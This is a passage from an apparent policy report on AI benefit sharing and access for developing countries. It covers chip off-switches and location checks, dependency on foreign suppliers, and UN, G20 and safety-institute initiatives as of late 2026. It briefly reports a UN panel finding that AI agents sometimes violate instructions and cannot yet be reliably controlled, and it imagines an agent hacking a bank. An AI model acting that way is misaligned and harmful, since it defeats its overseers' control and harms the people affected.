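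Reports by cloud providers cost less than visits, and they can reveal a customer renting enough computing power to train a dangerous model. They reassure the provider's government but may worry the recipient country, because they make its companies' activities visible abroad. The rules can also leave data-centre owners uncertain. According to Feng, American officials will decide case by case which owners may keep serving restricted customers under the November rule. Cloud companies could make reporting less one-sided by publishing how many customers they suspended in each country and why.

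### Controls built into chips

Controls built into chips would let a provider enforce an agreement after the chips had left its territory. The mildest version checks a chip's location by having a trusted server send it a message and time the reply. Since signals can't travel faster than light, a chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of it, so it can't be in China.

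An off-switch is much more powerful. The chip generates a random number and sends it to a licensing authority, which signs it with a secret key to create a licence. If the signature is valid, the chip works for, say, another 30 days. Nobody without the key can forge the signature, and the random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. If the authority refuses to sign, the chip stops working when its current licence runs out. A thief or smuggler would then have a useless chip, unless he could disable the control by tampering with the hardware.

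Location checks are closer to general use than off-switches. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that can show owners where their chips are. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) argues that off-switches could protect against theft and diversion, but in late 2026 they still appear to exist only as designs. The American chip rules of November rely on licences, reports and knowledge of customers, which suggests that the government doesn't yet see controls built into chips as a substitute for these measures. Any new control would also miss the many advanced chips already in use.

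An off-switch built into AI chips would reassure the provider but alarm nearly everyone else. *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* argues that such controls are meant to leave a government, in practice the American one, with the final say over AI development. A 2024 brief for the G20, co-written by the Indian non-profit IT for Change and published by T20 Brasil, demands that governments not control hardware remotely unless countries have agreed to it.

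This demand is reasonable, but its effect depends on whose agreement counts. If every G20 member has to agree, one member can block controls that all the others want. If only the importing country has to agree, the United States could offer Sorana a choice between chips with an off-switch and no chips. Sorana would probably sign, but its consent would not mean much.

The off-switch paper also discusses requiring several parties to approve each licence, which could be a better answer. Suppose the United States, Sorana and a neutral body each have a key, and a chip needs two signatures to keep working. If the United States refuses to sign for political reasons, Sorana and the neutral body can keep the chip running. If Sorana uses its chips to train a dangerous model, the United States and the neutral body can stop them. This protects each side against the other, but both depend on the neutral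 body and on the chipmaker not having kept a secret way around the system.

### Does benefit sharing buy consent?

Some critics of benefit sharing worry as much about kept promises as broken ones, because a provider that keeps its promise can make the recipient dependent on it. Suppose an American programme gives Sorana's ministries free use of a model for five years. The tax office rewrites its software to suit the model, schools train their teachers to use it, and local companies that might have offered an alternative go out of business. By the sixth year, replacing the model would cost $200 million. The American government could then ask for almost any concession that Sorana would prefer to paying that sum, such as mining rights, a weak data protection law or support at the UN. Sorana would agree without being openly threatened, so the agreement would look voluntary.

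This can happen without anyone planning it. The president who accepted the free model may also have left office by the time the requests arrive, in which case the people who consented are not the ones who face the consequences. Wiaterek and Snoeij warn that "sharing" may mirror dependency, and that talk of "benefits" can hide the extraction that produced them. The civil society statement against "AI extractivism", which CIPESA (2026) also published, describes AI as having consolidated "neocolonial structures". On this view, benefit sharing gives countries back a small part of what they helped to produce, if they accept the owner's rules.

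Putting the computers in Sorana wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. *Compute North vs. Compute South* argues that states that host AI compute are better placed to impose their rules on AI than states that don't. But Data & Society's *Rethinking AI Sovereignty in and from the Majority World* points out that a company can sell a "sovereign cloud" with local hardware while someone abroad still controls its default settings. Sorana's parliament could regulate the data center and still have no practical way to run it if the company left.

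But refusing the offer wouldn't make Sorana independent, because its ministries and citizens would still buy foreign AI. Nayara was an ordinary commercial customer, and so were most of the people who lost access to Anthropic's models in June. No agreement between governments entitled them to an explanation or a replacement. Sorana could avoid foreign AI altogether, but *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Martinet, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes the choice for states without frontier models as one between dependency and weakness, since a state that limits its use of these models may fall behind economically and militarily.

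This reply is an argument against refusing all benefit sharing, but it doesn't justify every offer. A free model can make schools and offices dependent on a provider when they would never have bought the model themselves. Before accepting an offer, a government could ask what the country would have left if the provider withdrew after five years. The country would still have any power lines, trained engineers and datasets, but a subsidised subscription would leave people used to a service they might not be able to afford.

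### Ways to depend less

Two suppliers protect a country if they are unlikely to fail together. If each has a 10% chance of cutting the country off in a given year, and the two are independent, the chance of losing both that year is 1%. But two American suppliers aren't independent. Around the time the US government suspended Anthropic's models, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, according to CNA. A second supplier in China or Europe would offer more protection, though it would be subject to another government's laws.

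A second supplier is also of little use if moving to it takes a year. The World Bank recommends making switching easy, and Schoemaker wants governments to require it by law. They could write it into procurement rules and refuse contracts without exit rights. He is sceptical of national champions, because a domestic model that locks in its users replaces one form of dependence with another. Switching will always cause some problems, since a prompt that works well with one model may work badly with the next. A ministry could find these problems in advance by running its helpline on the backup model for one day every few months.

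Open-weight models protect best against withdrawal, since nobody can recall a downloaded copy. But a country that relies on them can't count on getting better ones. According to Feng, the November chip rule could delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5 until 2027, and if Moonshot lost all its overseas computing power, its major releases could come more than a year apart instead of about six months. Both companies have published some of the best open-weight models. A US rule aimed at China may therefore also weaken the outside option of countries that use Chinese models.

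With pooled procurement, countries buy together to get better terms. Thirty small countries that each spend $2 million a year on AI could offer a supplier a $60 million contract and ask for stable prices, exportable data and a guaranteed replacement if a model is discontinued. These terms would protect them from the supplier's own decisions. They wouldn't have prevented the June suspension, because Anthropic had no legal choice, but a guaranteed replacement could have made it much less disruptive.

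Only governments can promise not to order a suspension. *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, a think-tank paper for the G7 by Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, proposes enforceable guarantees of safe and durable access to compute, data, models and platforms, including binding access rights, continuity clauses and shared infrastructure. The United States belongs to the G7, so it would have to accept limits on orders like the one in June. A workable clause might allow a suspension for listed security reasons, require the government to show its evidence to an independent panel within a week, and keep hospitals connected to a safe alternative in the meantime.

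Bioni and colleagues don't specify who would enforce the guarantees or what consequences a violation would have. They also don't make clear that countries outside the G7 could claim them. For the Global South, they recommend investment, knowledge transfer and partnerships with AI laboratories. These are useful, but they don't give anyone a right to continued service. Developing countries would gain much more if they could bring complaints themselves.

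Martinet and colleagues' blueprint would reduce the need for such guarantees by having mid-sized economies build frontier models together. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* compares training a model to writing a book, and running it to printing copies. Thirty countries could split a $3 billion training bill at $100 million each, then each run the finished model on its own machines. If every member received a copy of the weights, none could switch off another's model. But more copies would also give thieves more places to steal from, so the partners would have to trust one another's security.

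It is uncertain whether the partners could keep up. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute and China 15%, which leaves about 10% for everyone else. But several Chinese developers share China's 15%, so a single project with 5% might match one of them. According to the blueprint, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But this includes people who grew up in Canada or India and now work in California, and the project would have to persuade them to leave. The project would probably also run mostly on American-designed chips, so the US government could slow it down.

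The blueprint is meant for countries that already have substantial AI resources. India could be a founding member, but Senegal would more likely join as a customer or junior partner. Senegal would then depend on several governments instead of one, which is safer if those governments are unlikely to agree to cut it off. A right to keep its own copy of the model would make it safer still, and Senegal should ask for that right before the partners have spent their money.

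## What has been agreed and delivered so far?

Governments have agreed many times since 2024 that developing countries should gain more from AI, and have given those countries more forums to discuss it, but delivery is far behind these agreements. The UN's proposed $3 billion fund for AI skills and computing power had no named donors in November 2026, and none of the initiatives described below offers access in return for safety commitments.

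Three tests help to compare these initiatives: whether money or access has reached developing countries, whether those countries had a say, and whether anyone tied the help to safety commitments. An initiative can pass one test and fail the others. For example, if an American company gave every Kenyan student a free chatbot subscription without consulting anyone in Kenya or attaching safety commitments, it would pass only the first test.

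### The General Assembly's resolutions

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first general resolution on AI, 78/265, without a vote. The United States drafted it, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it (Mills 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). The Assembly urged members to promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, to respect human rights throughout an AI system's life, and to help developing countries get access to the technology. The resolution does not cover military AI. The Assembly can only recommend the human rights protections, though Mills describes them as a requirement.

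China drafted resolution 78/311, which the Assembly adopted that July, also without a vote. It is mostly about capacity-building. Members called for more training and knowledge-sharing, and for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment. The United States supported the resolution even though a Chinese diplomat could use that last phrase against American chip controls. The United States risked little, because the resolution doesn't name those controls and couldn't have overturned them.

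Developing countries had a say in both texts, since any member could have broken the consensus. But neither text contains a sum of money or a deadline. Resolution 78/265 covers safety and access, but it doesn't make one depend on the other. If Kenya tested every AI system in its hospitals and Argentina tested none, both would have the same claim to help under the resolution.

In August 2025, the Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance through resolution 79/325, which it also adopted by consensus. The UN AI Advisory Body had recommended both a year earlier.

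### The scientific panel and the American vote against it

The secretary-general recommends the panel's 40 members, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. The panel publishes an annual assessment of existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects.

When the panel's first 40 nominees came before the General Assembly in February 2026, the United States insisted on a recorded vote. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that a vote had been held.

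The result shows how isolated the American position was, but not that every other country was enthusiastic. The count covers 121 of the UN's 193 members. The other 72 took no position, and many of them were probably absent.

Losing the vote did the United States little harm, because the panel can't inspect companies or give orders to governments, and it depends on what researchers and developers choose to publish. If American companies followed their government's lead and stopped cooperating with the panel, its reports would become less useful, especially to countries with no other way to find out what the strongest models can do.

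The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026. Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. The panel also found that no reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that AI agents already sometimes violate instructions.

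The panel's summary of the science is free advice for a ministry that has no AI specialists, and it could save months of work for officials who have had no time to study extreme risks. It is less useful for deciding what to do, because the panel is meant to leave policy to governments.

The panel held its second meeting in Barbados in November, according to the Emirati state news agency WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026). The day before the summit there, the panel published a brief on capacity-building that recommends testing AI systems in local languages to find out where they are unsafe. Vukosi Marivate, a panel member from the University of Pretoria, said that models do much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, but that more than 1,000 languages already have the basis to catch up, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer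 in der Geschichte der Menschheit*.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026, along with more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. This can't be literally true, because almost every country had adopted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. He may have been thinking of the Advisory Body's count of 118 countries outside the seven main initiatives. Still, the Dialogue clearly included more countries than the G7 or the early AI summits.

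The main result is a summary by the two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. It commits nobody to anything. The co-chairs recorded where they saw "emerging convergence", and governments didn't have to approve what they wrote. An abstract in UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas:

- AI can do a lot for development, if countries build capacity as well as getting access.
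- Gaps in computing power, data, connectivity and skills decide who benefits, so sustained investment is essential.
- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, at every stage of a system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring everyone together.

Closing the gaps in computing power and skills would cost the most, but the co-chairs named no sum, date or donor for it. Even the Copenhagen climate pledge had a sum and a date, so everyone could see when rich countries missed it.

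The agreement on human rights may also be weaker than it looks. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, reports that the Group of 77 and China never mentioned human rights, dignity or freedom in their joint statement at Geneva, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay all stressed human rights. The article argues that universal access to AI is the one recurring theme that could produce real commitments, because it fits the UN's existing work on development. It found very little in the statements about where governments could deal with AI's risks to peace and security.

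The secretary-general put safety first among his four priorities when he opened the Dialogue, whereas governments put capacity-building first in their written submissions. Neither priority led to a decision, which isn't surprising because the Dialogue's mandate is to hold discussions for up to two days a year. In January, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, had proposed a more ambitious format, in which the Dialogue would turn its priorities into a roadmap and follow it over several years. The next meeting is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis will co-chair it, according to the UN's page for the Dialogue. South Korea may want something more practical. Jahangir and Hendrix report that in September its president proposed a Global AI Hub that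 would give every country the basic benefits of AI.

### The safety summit in Barbados

On 23 November 2026 Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres called on member states to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support to help every country apply these measures, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants governments to develop it within a year. His term ends in December, so his successor will have to hold them to that deadline.

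The framework would not be a treaty. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told Mark Leon Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that countries would keep making different choices but could share terminology, comparable evaluations and information about serious incidents. Even this would help small countries. If Kenya and Jamaica used comparable methods, each could spend its money testing a different model and use the other's results. Gill also argued that safety work should cover more than frontier models, because risks arise wherever someone uses AI without safeguards or an understanding of local conditions.

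The summit has not produced concrete results so far. Berliner Zeitung describes its closing declaration as a political appeal without firm financial commitments, and found no evidence that the United States or China had agreed to anything. The United States was due to send a senior diplomat and Chinese experts were also expected, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Participants proposed that governments, companies and philanthropies give every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of chips. At $2 an hour per chip, five pools of a thousand chips each would cost about $88 million a year, which is affordable if funders are willing to provide the money.

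The gap in responding to computer security incidents would be even cheaper to close. Gill pointed out that high-income countries have 500 teams for this work, while low-income countries have six. There are about two dozen low-income countries, so most have no team. If a small team costs $2 million a year, giving one to each country without one would cost roughly $40 million a year.

Mottley and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, came closer to tying access to safety than anyone else at the summit, but they wanted to put the conditions on AI companies. Macron argued that companies should have to agree to the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before selling in a market. By then, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it. Mottley agreed that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should be able to cut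 off a model in an emergency. She wanted this to be "a condition of the sale".

Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a large supplier could reject such a condition, though it might accept the same condition from thirty countries buying together. The government could use the switch to disconnect a faulty model from its tax office, but not to stop an agent running in another country from attacking a Barbadian bank. Only the agent's operator or developer could stop that attack, so Mottley's demand for compensation may matter more than her demand for a switch.

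Support for stricter control of frontier models has grown since September. According to Head Topics, 32 countries and the European Commission now back the call by Norway and Finland, up from 22 leaders at its launch. Those countries are still about a sixth of the UN's members, and backing the call requires nothing of them.

### The proposed global fund

The idea of a global fund for AI dates from September 2024, when the UN AI Advisory Body recommended it along with the panel and the Dialogue. That month, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. They didn't create the fund, but asked the secretary-general to suggest voluntary ways of paying for AI capacity-building and stressed investment from companies and philanthropy, according to the UN's *Objective 5.9*.

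Guterres delivered his suggestions in 2025. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* describes several of them.

**AI development bonds** would make money available sooner. If donors promised $100 million a year for ten years, investors who want 4% interest would pay about $810 million for those promises today. Developing countries could buy equipment and train people right away, but almost $190 million of the donors' $1 billion would go to investors as interest. The bonds also depend on reliable promises from donors, so they can't replace donors.

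**Conditional debt forgiveness** would let a country spend money it owes its creditors on AI capacity instead. If a creditor cancelled $20 million of debt in return for $20 million of spending on training and cyber defence, the country would get trained people with money it would otherwise have had to repay. But if the country was never going to repay the debt, the swap would force it to spend money it doesn't have.

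**Performance-based grants** would depend on results agreed in advance by the fund and the recipient. Guterres proposed this to make spending accountable, but it could also tie funding to safety measures. For example, the fund could pay a second instalment once a country's new incident-response team had started work. The recipient would have to find money for the early steps, which is hardest for the poorest countries.

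After submitting the report, Guterres said he would soon begin consultations with governments and possible donors. In New Delhi in February 2026, he set a target of $3 billion for skills, data, affordable computing power and support for local AI industries, which he said was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (*Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*). In July he said he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. In November, more than two years after the Advisory Body's report, WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) still described the fund as a proposal. The Bridgetown declaration names no donors, and the fund has paid nothing out because it hasn't been set up.

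The target is modest. The five American companies that plan to invest about $775 billion in 2026 would spend $3 billion in roughly a day and a half. An equal split among 130 developing countries would give each about $23 million. If a national AI regulator costs $5 million a year, that would pay for one in each country for less than five years and leave nothing for computing power.

Contributions to the fund would also be voluntary, so no donor would owe a set share. Guterres would need either a formula for sharing the cost, like the nuclear agency's, or a few very generous donors.

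A related UN-supported network, through which national centres exchange training and knowledge on AI, has made more progress. It had 27 centres in five regions in November, according to WAM, and Eastleigh Voice reports that China was among the countries that nominated one. But governments can nominate existing centres, so the number doesn't measure how much new training anyone has received.

### The 2024 partnership, Current AI and private money

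In September 2024 the US State Department and eight companies, including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, announced the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI. Together they committed more than $100 million for access to models and computing power, for training, and for local datasets in developing countries.

A promise like this can be worth less than the headline figure, because companies can count their products at full price. Suppose a company gives African start-ups $10 million in credits for its cloud service. If providing that much service would cost $4 million, and half the credits expire unused, the company spends $2 million. The start-ups receive something useful, but they also build their products on that company's cloud.

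It is unclear how much of the $100 million arrived. The administration that announced the partnership left office four months later, and its successor has concentrated on selling AI packages instead. Developing countries had little say in the partnership, which the American government and American companies designed, and no obvious way to complain if the help stopped.

France and a group of philanthropies and companies launched Current AI at the Paris summit in February 2025, with $400 million and the aim of raising $2.5 billion over five years. It supports AI in the public interest, for example through open datasets and open-source tools. The governments that backed it at the launch included four developing countries (India, Kenya, Nigeria and Morocco) and Chile, a high-income country. Current AI therefore has a broader base than the American partnership and gives developing countries more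 of a voice.

Current AI's delivery to developing countries is hard to measure because open datasets and tools are available to everyone. A dataset of Swahili speech could be very valuable to a start-up in Nairobi, and perhaps even more valuable to a company in California. A fair count would include both the grants to organisations in developing countries and what people there build with these resources.

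In September 2026 the Gates Foundation pledged $1 billion to improve access to AI, according to AsiaOne's *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality* (2026). That is a third of what the UN wants to raise worldwide. The foundation doesn't need the consent of 193 governments, so it can act quickly, but those governments can't direct how it spends the money.

### New Delhi and the G20

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 ended with a declaration that 88 countries and international organisations endorsed, including the United States and China. Participants also presented a shared collection of tools for testing AI and a charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI, which encourages wider access to basic resources such as computing power and models. All of this is voluntary, so governments that signed are not required to share any computing power.

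The two frontier AI states rarely sign the same text on AI, so it matters that both signed. But the United States objected to the scientific panel in the same month, which suggests that it will accept broad language about access as long as no international body checks what happens. The charter lets each country decide whether to share models and datasets, which is less than the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had proposed.

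India has proposed Maitri, a platform for sharing computing power. If it opens to developers in countries such as Nepal or Ghana, India will have done more to share compute than the summit's declaration does. Gill said Switzerland will host the next AI summit in June 2027.

The G20's leaders meet in Miami in December and could still add something on computing power or safety to their innovation ministers' September statement. The United States, which is hosting, has shown little interest in common rules on either.

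### Developing countries in the network of safety institutes

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and develop testing methods. In November 2024 ten members formed an international network of these institutes: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya was the only developing country. India announced its own institute in January 2025, after the network had formed. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, which now refers to measurement, evaluation and science.

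Membership lets Kenya take part in joint tests. In one exercise, several institutes tested two models' safeguards in ten languages, including Kiswahili, and found that the safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English. Kenyan testers contributed knowledge of Kiswahili that their partners lacked, and gained experience with methods that few African governments have. The UN panel recommended tests like these in November.

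Membership in the network doesn't give Kenya a right to examine models before release, money for staff or priority in buying chips. The American and British institutes get pre-release access through their own agreements with leading developers. If Kenyan testers found that a model gave dangerous medical advice in Kiswahili, they could publish the result or warn the developer, but they couldn't make the developer fix it. Kenya's best reason to stay is probably that it learns faster as a member.

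The network is the only initiative here that regularly involves a developing country in testing frontier technology, but it includes only one of about 130 such countries. A regional seat for the African Union or a group of Southeast Asian states would reach many more if the members shared test results with governments that have no institute.

### How the initiatives compare

The scores in this table are rough and describe the situation in late November 2026.

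| Initiative | Did money or access reach developing countries? | Did they have a say? | Was it tied to safety commitments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolutions 78/265 and 78/311 | No | Yes, both passed by consensus | No, both are only recommendations |
| Scientific panel | Free scientific advice, no money | Partly, through experts from every region | No |
| Global Dialogue | No | Yes, but it took no decisions | No |
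| Bridgetown summit | No, only proposals | Yes, Barbados co-hosted it | Only in proposals for conditions on companies |
| Proposed global fund | No, it doesn't exist yet | Depends on its design | Possible through performance-based grants |
| UN capacity-building network | Some training, of unknown amount | Partly, governments nominate centres | No |
| US-led partnership of 2024 | Unclear | Little | No |
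| Current AI | Unclear | Partly, several backed it | No |
| New Delhi declaration | No new obligation to share | Yes, India hosted the talks | No |
| Network of safety institutes | Testing experience for Kenya | One founding member out of ten | Members test for safety but get no access in return |
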